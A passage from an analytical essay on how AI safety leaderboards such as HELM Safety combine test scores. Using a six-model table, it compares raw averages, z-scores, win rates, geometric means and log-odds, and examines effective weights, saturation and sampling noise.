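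Much of that 18% still comes from HarmBench. When two tests rise and fall together, the formula splits their joint contribution equally between them. SimpleSafetyTests gets 7.0 of its 8.7 points from this split with HarmBench, mainly because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the top scores on both tests and Grok 4 has the lowest on both. Without Grok 4, the effective weight of SimpleSafetyTests drops to 4.0%, and HarmBench's rises to 87.5%. Together, the four smaller tests' own spreads contribute only about 2.3% of the variance.

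XSTest has a low effective weight for a different reason. Its scores vary almost as much as AnthropicRedTeam's, but its effective weight is only about an eighth as large because its scores correlate less with the composite. Gemini 2.5 Pro is third on the composite but has the best XSTest score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is second on the composite but has the second-lowest XSTest score. XSTest is the only one of the five tests whose main purpose is to detect needless refusals, so there's no particular reason for it to agree with the rest. A test can have a low effective weight because it measures something different, so a low weight isn't always a sign of saturation.

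### How much the percentages can bear

With only six models and scores rounded to two decimals, the effective weights aren't precise enough to report as percentages to one decimal place. XSTest's scores differ by a few hundredths, and rounding could put each one off by up to 0.005. In the worst case, this rounding alone could move XSTest's effective weight by about 1.5 percentage points either way, so even its sign is uncertain. HarmBench's weight is more reliable, because rounding would typically move it by less than a percentage point. The choice of models affects the weights more than rounding does, as leaving out Grok 4 shows.

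The table doesn't show that HarmBench alone determines the ranking, despite the correlation of 0.995. HarmBench alone would put the six models in nearly the same order as the composite, with only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick changing places. But the average of the other four tests also gives the composite's order, except that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tie for first. HarmBench mainly changes the distances between the models. Scores span 14.4 points on the composite but only 3.5 points on the average of the other four tests, where the top three models are within a quarter of a point of one another.

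A test's effective weight describes its influence across the whole group of models and can be badly wrong for a particular pair. Gemini's composite is 0.008 higher than Llama's. Llama scores higher on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which reduces the gap by 0.006, while Gemini scores higher on BBQ, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest, which adds 0.014. Those last three tests have a combined effective weight of only 9%, yet they determine which of the two models comes third. The standard error of the gap is also about 0.008, so the result could easily be luck. By contrast, HarmBench accounts for the whole gap between the top two models, because GPT-5 leads Claude by six points on it and the differences on the other four tests cancel out exactly.

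Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure of importance, which they call the main effect: the fraction by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if one held a criterion fixed. If the criterion and the composite have a linear relationship, the main effect is the square of their correlation. On that assumption, the main effect is 99% for HarmBench, 67% for SimpleSafetyTests, 49% for AnthropicRedTeam, 35% for BBQ and 1% for XSTest.

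These figures add up to about 250% because, when tests move together, their shared variation is counted in each test's main effect. Main effects are never negative, which Paruolo and colleagues regard as an advantage over effective weights, and can allow for curved relationships. But they don't distinguish a test that moves the average from one that is only correlated with it. SimpleSafetyTests has a high main effect largely because its scores rise and fall with HarmBench's. Effective weight measures more directly how much a saturated test contributes to an average.

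The same calculation would work for the CAIS Risk Index. Lower scores on that index are better, but reversing every scale leaves the effective weights unchanged. The calculation requires each model's scores on all six tests, and the Center for AI Safety newsletter that introduced the index gives only averages, so its readers can't tell which tests account for the differences between models.

### Whether fading influence is a defect

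HELM Safety's arithmetic is correct, and Kaiyom and colleagues are open about how it works. A defender of the plain average can also argue that an effective weight of 0.5% is acceptable.

Under HELM Safety's nominal weights, a point lost on SimpleSafetyTests cancels a point gained on HarmBench, however close together the other models score. Suppose a seventh model matched GPT-5 on everything except SimpleSafetyTests, where it complied with half of the harmful requests. Its composite would be 0.882 instead of 0.982, which would put it fifth out of seven, behind Llama 4 Maverick. Adding this model to the table would also raise the effective weight of SimpleSafetyTests from 9% to 23% and lower HarmBench's to 69%. SimpleSafetyTests had little influence before only because none of the six models had failed it badly.

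It also seems reasonable for a test to stop affecting the ranking when all the models pass it. If they really are equally good at refusing plain requests for help with self-harm, that result can't help rank them. They clearly differ on HarmBench, where, on a rough reading of the scores, Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to about 60% of the requests and GPT-5 to about 2%. A safety ranking is better if it reflects that difference.

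Measures of weight based on rank order or variance suit exams that compare candidates with one another, but Cresswell (1987), in *A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components*, questions their use in exams that compare each candidate with a fixed standard. In a driving test, for example, the penalty for running a red light matters even if nobody runs one all week. Similarly, a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how much each failure counts against the model. Nominal weights are therefore more relevant than effective ones, although a minimum score on each test may serve the company better than any average.

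These are good arguments, and they refute the simplest complaint, that every test in an equally weighted average should influence the ranking equally, but two objections remain.

The published weights mislead people. Paruolo and colleagues point out that readers take weights as statements of importance, and that builders often choose them on that basis. In one common method, experts distribute 100 tokens among the criteria, giving more tokens to the more important ones. The builders then put the tokens into a formula that treats them as exchange rates. The results can be far from what anyone intended:

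- In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total of the main effects.
- In the 2009 Human Development Index, nominal weights ran from 11% to 33%, yet all four indicators were about equally influential. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic".
- In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators had the same nominal weight. One had a main effect of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth.

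HarmBench accounts for 88% of the gap between GPT-5's 0.98 and DeepSeek R1's 0.87 on HELM Safety. The two models tie on BBQ, the only one of the five tests devoted entirely to discrimination, and are within three points of each other on the other three. Readers might again mistake the gap for a general difference in safety, because Kaiyom and colleagues chose the tests to cover distinct risks. Better labelling would largely solve this problem. Paruolo and colleagues recommend that builders stop presenting nominal weights as importance and tell readers how influential each criterion is, which takes a few minutes to calculate for a table like this one.

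Labelling doesn't address the other objection, that models may score alike because a test distinguishes them poorly. The argument that a test everyone passes can't inform a ranking holds only if the models are as similar as their scores. On the logistic curve, a one-unit loss of the underlying trait lowers a model's score by 23 points from the middle of the scale, but by less than two points from a pass rate of 0.99. A developer could therefore let a model slip by a full unit on a nearly saturated test and make up the lost points by improving it less than a tenth of a unit on a test in the middle of its range. A point on one test always offsets the same number of points on another, as the defender says, but a point near the ceiling can represent a much larger change in the model.

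On BBQ's 999 questions, for example, Llama 4 Maverick got 7% wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 1% wrong. This sevenfold difference in errors lowers Llama's composite score by 1.2 points relative to Claude's. BBQ may also miss some differences between models, because a model that chooses well among set answers may still write something prejudiced in a long reply. Those differences don't affect the ranking, even though a fifth of the formula is assigned to discrimination.

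The few failures that remain near a ceiling can also be serious. Kaiyom and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except one, which was to write an email persuading strangers to hand over money. They thought it was revealing that models could fail at all on such obviously unsafe prompts. One such failure lowers a model's score by at most 0.01 on the test and 0.002 on the composite, and the change in the composite disappears when the leaderboard rounds to two decimals.

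The case against the plain average is therefore strongest when there is independent reason to think a test distinguishes poorly between models, such as other evidence of differences that its scores don't show.

Changing the nominal weights is an obvious but limited response. Beauducel and Kock take the strict view that if builders have reasons for their weights, letting incidental features of the data alter them is hard to justify. Their formula adjusts for correlations between criteria so that the criteria's squared correlations with the composite are in the intended proportions.

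Paruolo and colleagues tried a similar exercise on five real indices. In four of them, achieving the intended balance required giving some criteria negative weights. In a safety score, a negative weight would penalise a model for behaving more safely, which would be hard to defend. Positive weights large enough to restore a saturated test's influence would magnify the remaining differences in its scores, including those due to luck. Z-scores have the same problem.

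Stringer also objects that many exam candidates plan their time by the marks available for each question, so changing the weights afterwards would mean judging them by rules they had not prepared for. AI developers who had worked towards a published formula could make the same complaint.

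## Z-scores, where small noisy differences are enlarged

In a raw average, the test with the widest spread usually has the most influence. Some builders avoid this by standardizing the scores, then averaging each model's z-scores instead of its raw scores. Every test then has the same spread, so none has more influence just because its raw scores vary more or come in larger units.

Standardizing can also bring a test's influence closer to its nominal weight. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well 14 AI systems build web apps, using 24 measures that range from code quality to accessibility. The weights come from 141 survey responses that ranked the measures by importance. The benchmark uses z-scores to give the measures "consistent discriminability", so that the weights have more effect on the overall score.

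Stanford doesn't standardize HELM Safety's scores, but the six-model table shows what would happen if it did.

### What dividing by the spread does

With five tests, a model's mean z-score is

mean z = ⅕ × the sum over the tests of (x_j − mean_j) / spread_j

Subtracting the mean shifts every model equally, so only the division affects the ranking. Dividing by the spread has the same effect as multiplying each raw score by a weight of 0.2 / spread_j and adding the results. The weight is 0.94 for HarmBench, whose spread is 0.213, and 16.5 for XSTest, whose spread is 0.012. One point on XSTest therefore counts as much as about 17.5 points on HarmBench, although the two tests had equal weight in the raw mean.

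| Test | HarmBench points that offset one point | Effective weight, raw mean | Effective weight, mean z |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 1 | 82% | 26% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 7.7 | 9% | 22% |
| BBQ | 10.6 | 5% | 16% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 14.5 | 4% | 26% |
| XSTest | 17.5 | 0.5% | 11% |

Z-scores do much to balance the tests' influence. XSTest's influence is still below 20%, because its scores correlate weakly with those of the other tests and standardizing doesn't change correlations.

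Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the differences between models, whether those differences are real or due to chance. If six models were equally safe and their scores differed only by luck, their z-scores would still have a standard deviation of one, and the lucky models would gain as much as if they were really safer.

### How much of the spread is noise

A test's noise share is the part of its observed variance that comes from sampling noise, which equals one minus its reliability. Averaging the squared standard error, p(1 − p) / n, over the six models estimates the noise variance. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 450 prompts, and p(1 − p) averages 0.0305, so the estimated noise variance is 0.0305 / 450 = 0.000068. The observed variance is 0.000147, so noise makes up about 46% of it. The table below repeats the calculation for the other tests, using prompt counts from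 Stanford AIMS.

| Test | Prompts | Spread (points) | Noise (points) | Noise (z-score units) | Noise share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 450 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 46% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 29% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 995 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 10% |
| BBQ | 999 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 10% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 21.3 | 2.1 | 0.10 | 1% |

HarmBench has the most noise in points, but noise makes up the smallest share of its variance because the models' scores differ so much. AnthropicRedTeam's spread is nearly as small as XSTest's, yet only a tenth of its variance is noise, since it has more than twice as many prompts and slightly higher scores. A small spread alone therefore doesn't show that a test is unreliable.

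Standardizing leaves these shares unchanged, because it divides the real differences and the noise by the same number. But it changes how much each test counts, giving the two noisiest tests much more influence. On these estimates, noise rises from about 1% of the variance in the raw composite to about 8% in the mean z-score.

The estimates are rough, partly because there are only six models. Computing the observed variance with a divisor of five instead of six is fairer, because the models' scores lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean. This lowers the noise share to 38% for XSTest and 24% for SimpleSafetyTests.

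Some of the spread in XSTest scores probably reflects real differences between the models. If all six had the same true pass rate, a spread this large would occur only about 2% of the time. On SimpleSafetyTests, most of the real variation comes from Grok 4's low score. Without Grok 4, the noise share rises to 86%, or 69% with the fairer divisor.

Several features of the data would change the estimates further:

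- **Graded scores.** Stanford AIMS records partial marks for SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam, so the formula overstates their noise. If every imperfect answer on SimpleSafetyTests had scored 0.5 instead of zero, the noise share would drop from 29% to about 14%.
- **Shared prompts.** All the models answer the same prompts, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together and adds little to the spread. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests the variance of the difference between two models was close to the variance of one model's score, or about half of what independent errors would give. If the same held here, every noise share in the table would roughly halve. Wang's data come from tests of correctness, however, and safety tests may behave differently.
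- **Judge error.** Some misjudgements are random and add to the noise. Others affect one model more than the rest, perhaps because of how it words its refusals, and the formula counts the resulting gap as a real difference. One standard deviation is only five or six prompts on XSTest, compared with about 85 on HarmBench, so a few misread answers can move a model a long way.
- **Rounding.** Scores rounded to two decimals have a rounding variance of about 0.000008. That is negligible for HarmBench but nearly 6% of the observed variance on XSTest.

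The number of HarmBench prompts is uncertain. Kaiyom and colleagues listed 321 when they launched the leaderboard, but the later records have 400. The noise share is about 1% with either number.

Models can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each setup 30 times. On one question-answering task, the best prompting strategy outscored the second-best in only 77% of runs. Results varied even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely next word.

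For answers marked right or wrong, p(1 − p) / n already includes the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, so adding it again would count it twice. Testers can reduce this variation by running every prompt several times and averaging the results. Wang found that on most tests it is larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so repeated runs could make small differences much easier to detect.

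### The gap between Claude and Gemini

The models come in the same order on both composites, but the distances between them change a great deal.

| Model | Raw mean | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.581 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 0.577 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 | −0.172 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.866 | −0.626 |
| Grok 4 | 0.838 | −1.099 |

In the raw mean, Claude leads Gemini by 5.6 points, mostly because it scored 0.92 on HarmBench and Gemini scored 0.65. That 27-point difference corresponds to about 108 requests, but only 1.3 standard deviations. On XSTest, Gemini leads by 0.99 to 0.96. Those three points correspond to 13 or 14 prompts and amount to 2.5 standard deviations, nearly twice Claude's lead on HarmBench.

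Gemini's lead on XSTest is probably real, since it is almost three times its standard error, but its size is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one point to five, or from 0.8 to 4.1 standard deviations, so the lead's effect on the composite could be anywhere from modest to very large.

If Gemini had given one more fully safe answer among the 100 SimpleSafetyTests prompts, it would have scored 0.98 instead of 0.97 on that test. Its mean z-score would have been 0.637 and Claude's 0.570, putting Gemini second. The same answer would have raised Gemini's raw mean by 0.002, leaving it 5.4 points behind.

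An even smaller change, an increase of 0.0006 in Gemini's SimpleSafetyTests score, would reverse the order. Rounding alone could hide a difference eight times that size, so we can't tell from the Future of Life Institute's table which of the two models has the higher mean z-score.

With independent binomial errors, Claude's lead in the raw mean is about eight times its standard error. The z-score lead of 0.004 is about a fiftieth of its standard error, which is about 0.23 if we treat the means and spreads as fixed.

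The near-tie between Claude and Gemini also depends on including Grok, which isn't close to either of them. Without Grok, the other five models have a much smaller spread on SimpleSafetyTests, so Gemini's three-point deficit there grows from 1.1 standard deviations to 2.6. Claude's lead over Gemini widens to 0.516 against 0.162, even though their raw scores are the same.

### A test that nearly every model fails

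Noise can be worse at the floor. Suppose five models each attempt 50 hard tasks and solve 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1 of them. The mean is 0.8 tasks and the standard deviation is 0.75. If every model had a true success rate of 1.6%, chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 0.79, so the results give no reason to think the models differ.

Their z-scores still look large. The model that solved two tasks gets (2 − 0.8) / 0.75, or about +1.6. The models that solved one get +0.27, and those that solved none get −1.07. By comparison, GPT-5 scored 30 points above the average on HarmBench, and its z-score was only +1.4. In a composite of five tests, solving the second task would add 0.27 to a model's score, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude in the table above.

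The top model on a test like this has probably been lucky, so its score overstates its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much luck inflates the best scores on 14 benchmarks. On Tau2 Airline, which has only 50 tasks, the correction lowered the leader's score by 3.07 points and left five of the seven models in the leading group. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in that group. Standardizing the scores on such a test does not remove this inflation, so it carries over into the composite.

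In a group of M models, no z-score can be further from zero than √(M − 1), and a model reaches that limit when all the others are tied. If four of five models solved none of 50 tasks, the fifth would get a z-score of +2 whether it solved one task or all 50.

### When every model has the same score

If all the models tie on a test, the spread is zero and the z-score is 0 / 0, which is undefined. Builders can leave the test out or give every model a zero, and the ranking will be the same either way.

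*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) adds 10⁻⁹ to the standard deviation before dividing, so every z-score is zero when the models are tied. This constant is too small to keep differences from being enlarged when the spread is small but not zero.

A test on which models score almost perfectly can therefore suddenly affect the ranking. If all six models passed all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, the test would have no effect. If one model then gave a single unsafe answer, its z-score on the test would be −2.24 and the others would each get +0.45. In the five-test mean, that answer would lower the model by 0.54 relative to the others, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and Claude. In the raw mean, it would lower the model by 0.002. Adding 0.01 to the standard deviation instead of 10⁻⁹ would cut the penalty by nearly three quarters, but the builder would need a reason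 for choosing that number.

Comparing just two models is an extreme case, because any difference between them gives z-scores of +1 and −1. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an invented example with tests of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. One model gets 100 answers right on the smallest test and the other gets 115, while they tie on the two large ones. Even in a raw average, the smallest test supplies nearly all the uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.9 points in favour of the second model to one point in favour of the first. If z-scores were used, they would be undefined on the two large tests, and the comparison would depend only on the smallest. The z-scores on that test would be the same if the second model had got 101 answers right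 instead of 115.

### Other ways to rescale

The same problem arises in tuning machine-learning algorithms. *Practical and sample efficient zero-shot HPO* (Winkelmolen, Ivkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how to choose a short list of configurations, or training settings, meant to include at least one that works well on any new dataset. Choosing the list required averaging error rates over dozens of datasets, some much harder than others. The paper compares five ways of averaging by whether a dataset with a wide range of error rates dominates the result, and whether a dataset on which every configuration performs about equally well has little effect on it.

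| Method | Prevents wide-ranging datasets from dominating | Keeps datasets with similar results unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | no | yes |
| Ranks | yes | no |
| Z-scores | yes | no |
| Min-max | yes | no |
| Relative error difference | yes | yes |

Min-max rescaling sets the worst score on each dataset to 0 and the best to 1. Like z-scores and ranks, it magnifies small differences when all the configurations perform alike. On the six-model table, it would put Claude ahead of Gemini by only 0.729 to 0.711, and one more safe answer on SimpleSafetyTests would again put Gemini ahead.

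Winkelmolen and colleagues prefer the relative error difference, which compares an error rate a with a reference error rate b:

relative error difference = (a − b) / max(a, b)

A reduction from 40% to 30% then counts the same as one from 4% to 3%, while one from 32% to 31% counts for little. This is useful for safety tests because halving a model's failures counts the same whether it starts with many or few.

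The measure works well for the invented floor example, where error rates range from 96% to 100%, so the largest relative difference is 4%. Near the ceiling, however, it can still magnify noise. A model with one unsafe answer in 100 has a relative error difference of −67% from a model with three, although the gap could easily be luck. The problem is worse when the reference model has no failures, because every model with any failures then differs from it by 100%. This was less of a problem for Winkelmolen and colleagues, because their datasets had at least 3,000 rows each, with a quarter reserved for testing, and they averaged over 40 or more datasets.

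Liu and colleagues' z-scores also avoid much of the problem, because they divide by the standard deviation of individual results across the whole dataset, not the standard deviation of the models' averages. For answers marked right or wrong, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall pass rate. It is 0.175 for XSTest and 0.466 for HarmBench, so a point on XSTest would be worth 2.7 points on HarmBench instead of 17.5.

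If we treat every HELM answer as simply right or wrong, Claude's composite under this version is 0.157 and Gemini's is 0.033. The gap is about four times its standard error. However, a test on which the models' averages hardly differ still has little influence on the ranking, so the method only partly makes each test's influence match its assigned weight.

### When z-scores work well

Z-scores are easier to defend when many models take many well-measured tests. ScoringBench, for instance, compares models that predict numbers from tables of data and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It covers 101 datasets that differ in scale and difficulty, so averaging the raw scores would make little sense. Landsgesell and colleagues publish rankings by both mean z-score and average rank. They argue that z-scores, unlike ranks, preserve how far apart the models are.

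The two rankings agree closely, with an average correlation of about 0.97 across 44 measures of performance. This suggests that the choice between them rarely matters, but it doesn't show that either handles noise well, since ranks also turn tiny differences into full places. Using many datasets protects better against noise, because an unreliable dataset has a nominal weight of about 1% in ScoringBench, while an unreliable test in HELM Safety would have 20%. The spread is also more stable when calculated from 51 models than from six.

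Z-scores can also reveal real differences that a raw mean almost hides. On BBQ, Claude leads Llama by six points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Even if related questions tripled the standard error, the lead would still be more than twice as large. This lead is equivalent to less than a tenth of the gap between the best and worst models in the raw composite, but it adds 0.6 to the difference in mean z-scores, about a third of the corresponding gap.

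The raw composites of Gemini and Llama are only about one standard error apart, but their mean z-scores differ by 0.75, about three standard errors, because standardizing gives more weight to the three tests on which Gemini did better. Two of those tests, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, are well measured despite their small spreads. Someone building a composite who wanted those tests to matter would have reason to prefer the z-scores.

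Measuring XSTest more precisely would not justify the weight that z-scores give it. Even if XSTest had a million prompts and almost no noise, a spread of 1.2 points would make each XSTest point count as much as 17.5 HarmBench points. That ratio reflects how similar the six models' XSTest scores are, not how much harm a needless refusal does compared with an answer that helps someone commit a crime.

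## Win rates, geometric means and weights computed from the data

Averaging z-scores rescales each test but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between models. Win rates keep only the order of the models. A model's win rate on a test is the share of other models it beats, and its composite score is the average of its win rates across tests. Stanford ranked models this way on the original HELM leaderboard, a broad test of language models that came before HELM Safety. Its tests used different metrics, so averaging the raw scores would have made little sense.

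### Counting wins

In the Future of Life Institute's six-model table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Llama 4 Maverick by 26 points on HarmBench and Llama leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by one point, but each lead counts as one win. Gemini beats two models on HarmBench, one on SimpleSafetyTests, two on BBQ, and all five on both AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest. It therefore wins 15 of 25 comparisons, a win rate of 0.60.

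Gemini has no ties, but every other model does, and builders count ties in at least three ways.

| Model | Tie = half a win | Tie = no win | Tie = full win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

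The forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) counts a tie as half a win. On that convention, a win rate is an average rank in another form:

mean win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

where M is the number of models. GPT-5's average rank over the five tests is 2.0, so its win rate is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. A Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century, gives M − 1 points to the top model on each test, M − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. Without ties, it always produces the same ranking as the mean win rate.

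Win rates restore most of the influence that saturated tests lose in a raw mean. The effective weights are 29% for HarmBench, 25% for AnthropicRedTeam, 24% for SimpleSafetyTests, 15% for BBQ and 7% for XSTest, close to the z-score weights. But win rates also depend on some very small differences. Of the table's 75 comparisons, each between two models on one test, seven are ties and 15 rest on a gap of 0.01.

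Noise has a limited effect on win rates, however, because no single test can change a model's composite by more than 0.2. With one more safe answer on SimpleSafetyTests, Gemini would have moved ahead of Claude on z-scores, but its win rate would have risen only from 0.60 to 0.62.

How ties are counted matters most at the ends of the scale. Suppose five of the six models passed every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests and the sixth gave one unsafe answer. That answer would lower its composite relative to the others by 0.12 if a tie is half a win, 0.04 if a tie is no win, and 0.20 if a tie is a full win. At the floor, if one model solves a single task and the rest solve none, it gains 0.12 if a tie is half a win, 0.20 if a tie is no win, and 0.04 if a tie is a full win. Counting only outright wins rewards a lone success at the floor more than it penalizes a lone failure at the ceiling, which is an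 odd choice for a safety score. Under all three conventions, a model that failed all 100 prompts would lose no more than one that failed a single prompt.

### The case for ranks

In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) argue that benchmarks should combine rankings instead of scores. Their ideal is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the individual tests' rankings on the fewest pairs of models. Finding it can take an impractical amount of computing, so they approximate it with Borda counts.

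A simulation tested the idea on invented scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks, with a known true order. It corrupted some tasks by reversing the order of the systems. Corrupting two, three or five tasks, depending on how clearly the systems differed, was enough to push the error of the plain average above 0.75, on a scale where 1 means a completely reversed ranking. A two-stage Borda count, which ranks the systems on each question and then on each task, reached the same error only after 10 or 11 tasks were corrupted.

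In another experiment, Colombo and colleagues multiplied one task's scores by a constant. This changes the average but not the ranks, and they report errors above 90% after multiplying by as little as two. That figure is surprisingly high, because doubling the scores on a task that still follows the true order shouldn't nearly reverse the overall ranking. Still, a task in large enough units will dominate any raw average.

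HELM Safety's tests all run from 0 to 1 already, so differing units aren't a problem there. Saturation still resembles a rescaling, because it shrinks the gaps between models and leaves their order mostly intact, so a method that ignores scale also ignores the shrinkage. This is an advantage in the rescaling experiment, because multiplying a score by a constant leaves the ratio of real differences to noise unchanged. Near a ceiling, however, the real differences shrink faster than the noise, and a ranking doesn't show this.

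On real benchmarks, the choice between average score and Borda count made a modest difference. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two rankings was 0.92 for 105 systems on GLUE, a set of language tasks, and 0.82 for 15 systems on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. The top system was the same under both methods on each benchmark, but the system that ranked third on XTREME by average score ranked sixth by Borda count.

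### How extra models change the order

A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) give an example in which one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second model wins two of the three tests. Adding a weaker model that scores 9, 9 and 9 leaves the original two tied at a win rate of 0.67, because the first beats the new model on all three tests and the second beats it on only two. Adding another model like it puts the first model ahead.

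In HELM's own results for 37 models, Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the smaller Cohere Medium was included. They expect such reversals to be common because companies often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths. A developer could even push its own model to the top by submitting many slightly worse copies of it.

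The six-model table can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose Google added models that scored one point below Gemini on every test. Gemini would beat each of them on all five tests, Claude would beat them on three, and GPT-5 would beat them on three and tie on one. Adding one such model would bring Gemini level with Claude. Adding four would put Gemini first, with a win rate of 0.78 against 0.76 for GPT-5, although Gemini would still fail 35% of HarmBench. Gemini would gain this much because its narrow leads on AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest count as full wins. The added models would not change the raw mean of any existing model.

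Statistical tests don't prevent these reversals. *Absolute Ranking* (Jing and Liu, 2024) constructs a case with 500 problems in which algorithm B beats algorithm A on 400. With one other algorithm present, B has the better average rank, at 1.2 against 1.8. With 97 more, A has the better average rank, at 79.4 against 98.2. Both differences are statistically significant.

Perlitz and colleagues also call HELM's win rate unreliable. They repeatedly drew a new set of 16 test scenarios from the existing ones and recalculated the ranking. Neighbouring models at the top changed places about 22% of the time, so they concluded that naming a single best model on HELM was pointless. But much of that instability comes from having only 16 scenarios, and a raw mean might have been unstable too. A more specific objection to win rates is that a model's result depends on which other models are included. Stanford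 used mean scores instead in HELM Capabilities, a 2025 leaderboard, both for this reason and because win rates react to small variations in the scores.

Mean win rates are harder than plain averages to game by training on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examined how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data for it to reach first place, assuming that training on a test raises the model's score on it to 100%. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, a typical model needed 16 subjects under a plain average and 44.5 under the mean win rate. On the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, it needed 13 tasks under a plain average and 22 under the mean win rate.

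Those figures describe the median model, which is usually far from the top. The results are less clear for models that could reach first place with five tests or fewer, partly because there were so few of them. On MMLU, 14% of the 22 models could do so under the average and 5% under the win rate, with wide margins of error. On a saturated test, cheating can also improve a model's rank more under win rates than under the average. If Llama's BBQ score rose from 0.93 to 1.00, its raw mean would increase by 0.014, enough for third place. On win rates, it would move from last to first on that test and from fourth to second overall.

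### Geometric means

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root. With five equally weighted tests it is

G = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅)^(1/5)

In a geometric mean of five scores, the effect of improving one score depends on the ratio of its new value to its old one. An increase from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the score and raises the composite by about 15%, because 2^(1/5) is 1.149. An increase from 0.97 to 0.99, which is twice as many points, raises the composite by about 0.4%.

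The geometric mean therefore does not help a saturated test distinguish between models. On the six-model table, it gives 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.97 for Claude, 0.90 for both Gemini and Llama, 0.84 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.80 for Grok. The order is the same as for the raw mean, but the models with low HarmBench scores fall further behind. HarmBench accounts for 87% of the variance in the logarithm of the composite, compared with 82% of the variance in the raw mean.

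A builder might choose a geometric mean because it makes a serious weakness harder to offset. That is a sensible aim for a safety score, but the penalty grows as scores fall, even when the difference is noise. On a test of 50 tasks, solving two instead of one doubles the score and raises the composite by 15%. A zero on any test makes the composite zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose BBQ score of 0.00 in the 2026 AI Safety Index is probably a scoring error, would get an overall safety score of zero.

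The choice between pass rates and failure rates also matters for a geometric mean, though not for an arithmetic mean. Raising a pass rate from 0.97 to 0.99 cuts the failure rate from 0.03 to 0.01, which lowers the geometric mean of five failure rates by about 20%. AutoGluon's forecasting tool fev reports a win rate and a "skill score", which is one minus the geometric mean of relative errors. This suits forecasting, where errors are rarely exactly zero. But in the six-model table, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini each have a recorded failure rate of zero on at least one test, so a geometric mean of failure rates would give all three a perfect composite, whatever their HarmBench results.

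### Log-odds

Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale. The log-odds of a pass rate p are

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Converting scores to log-odds reverses the logistic curve, so if the curve is right and a = 1, equal differences in log-odds are equal differences in the underlying trait. An improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, as does one from 0.01 to 0.02, while one from 0.65 to 0.66 adds only 0.04.

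Of the rules so far, log-odds come closest to undoing the compression near a ceiling, but they also amplify sampling noise. The standard error of a log-odds score is about 1 / √(n p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of prompts. It is 0.10 for a pass rate of 0.65 on 400 prompts, but 1.0 for a pass rate of 0.99 on 100 prompts, which is as large as the log-odds gap between pass rates of 0.50 and 0.73.

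Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so perfect scores need a correction. Statisticians commonly add half a success and half a failure to each count. With that correction, the mean log-odds are 3.86 for Claude and 3.84 for Gemini. Adding a tenth instead of a half puts Gemini very slightly ahead, with both at about 4.20. The order changes because a smaller correction gives a perfect score higher log-odds, and Gemini's perfect score on AnthropicRedTeam, which has nearly 1,000 prompts, gains more from this than Claude's on SimpleSafetyTests.

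### Weights from entropy and CRITIC

Some methods keep the average but calculate its weights from the scores. They are common in engineering, where designers compare options on criteria such as cost, mass and emissions. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) calls such weights objective because they depend on properties of the data rather than expert opinion.

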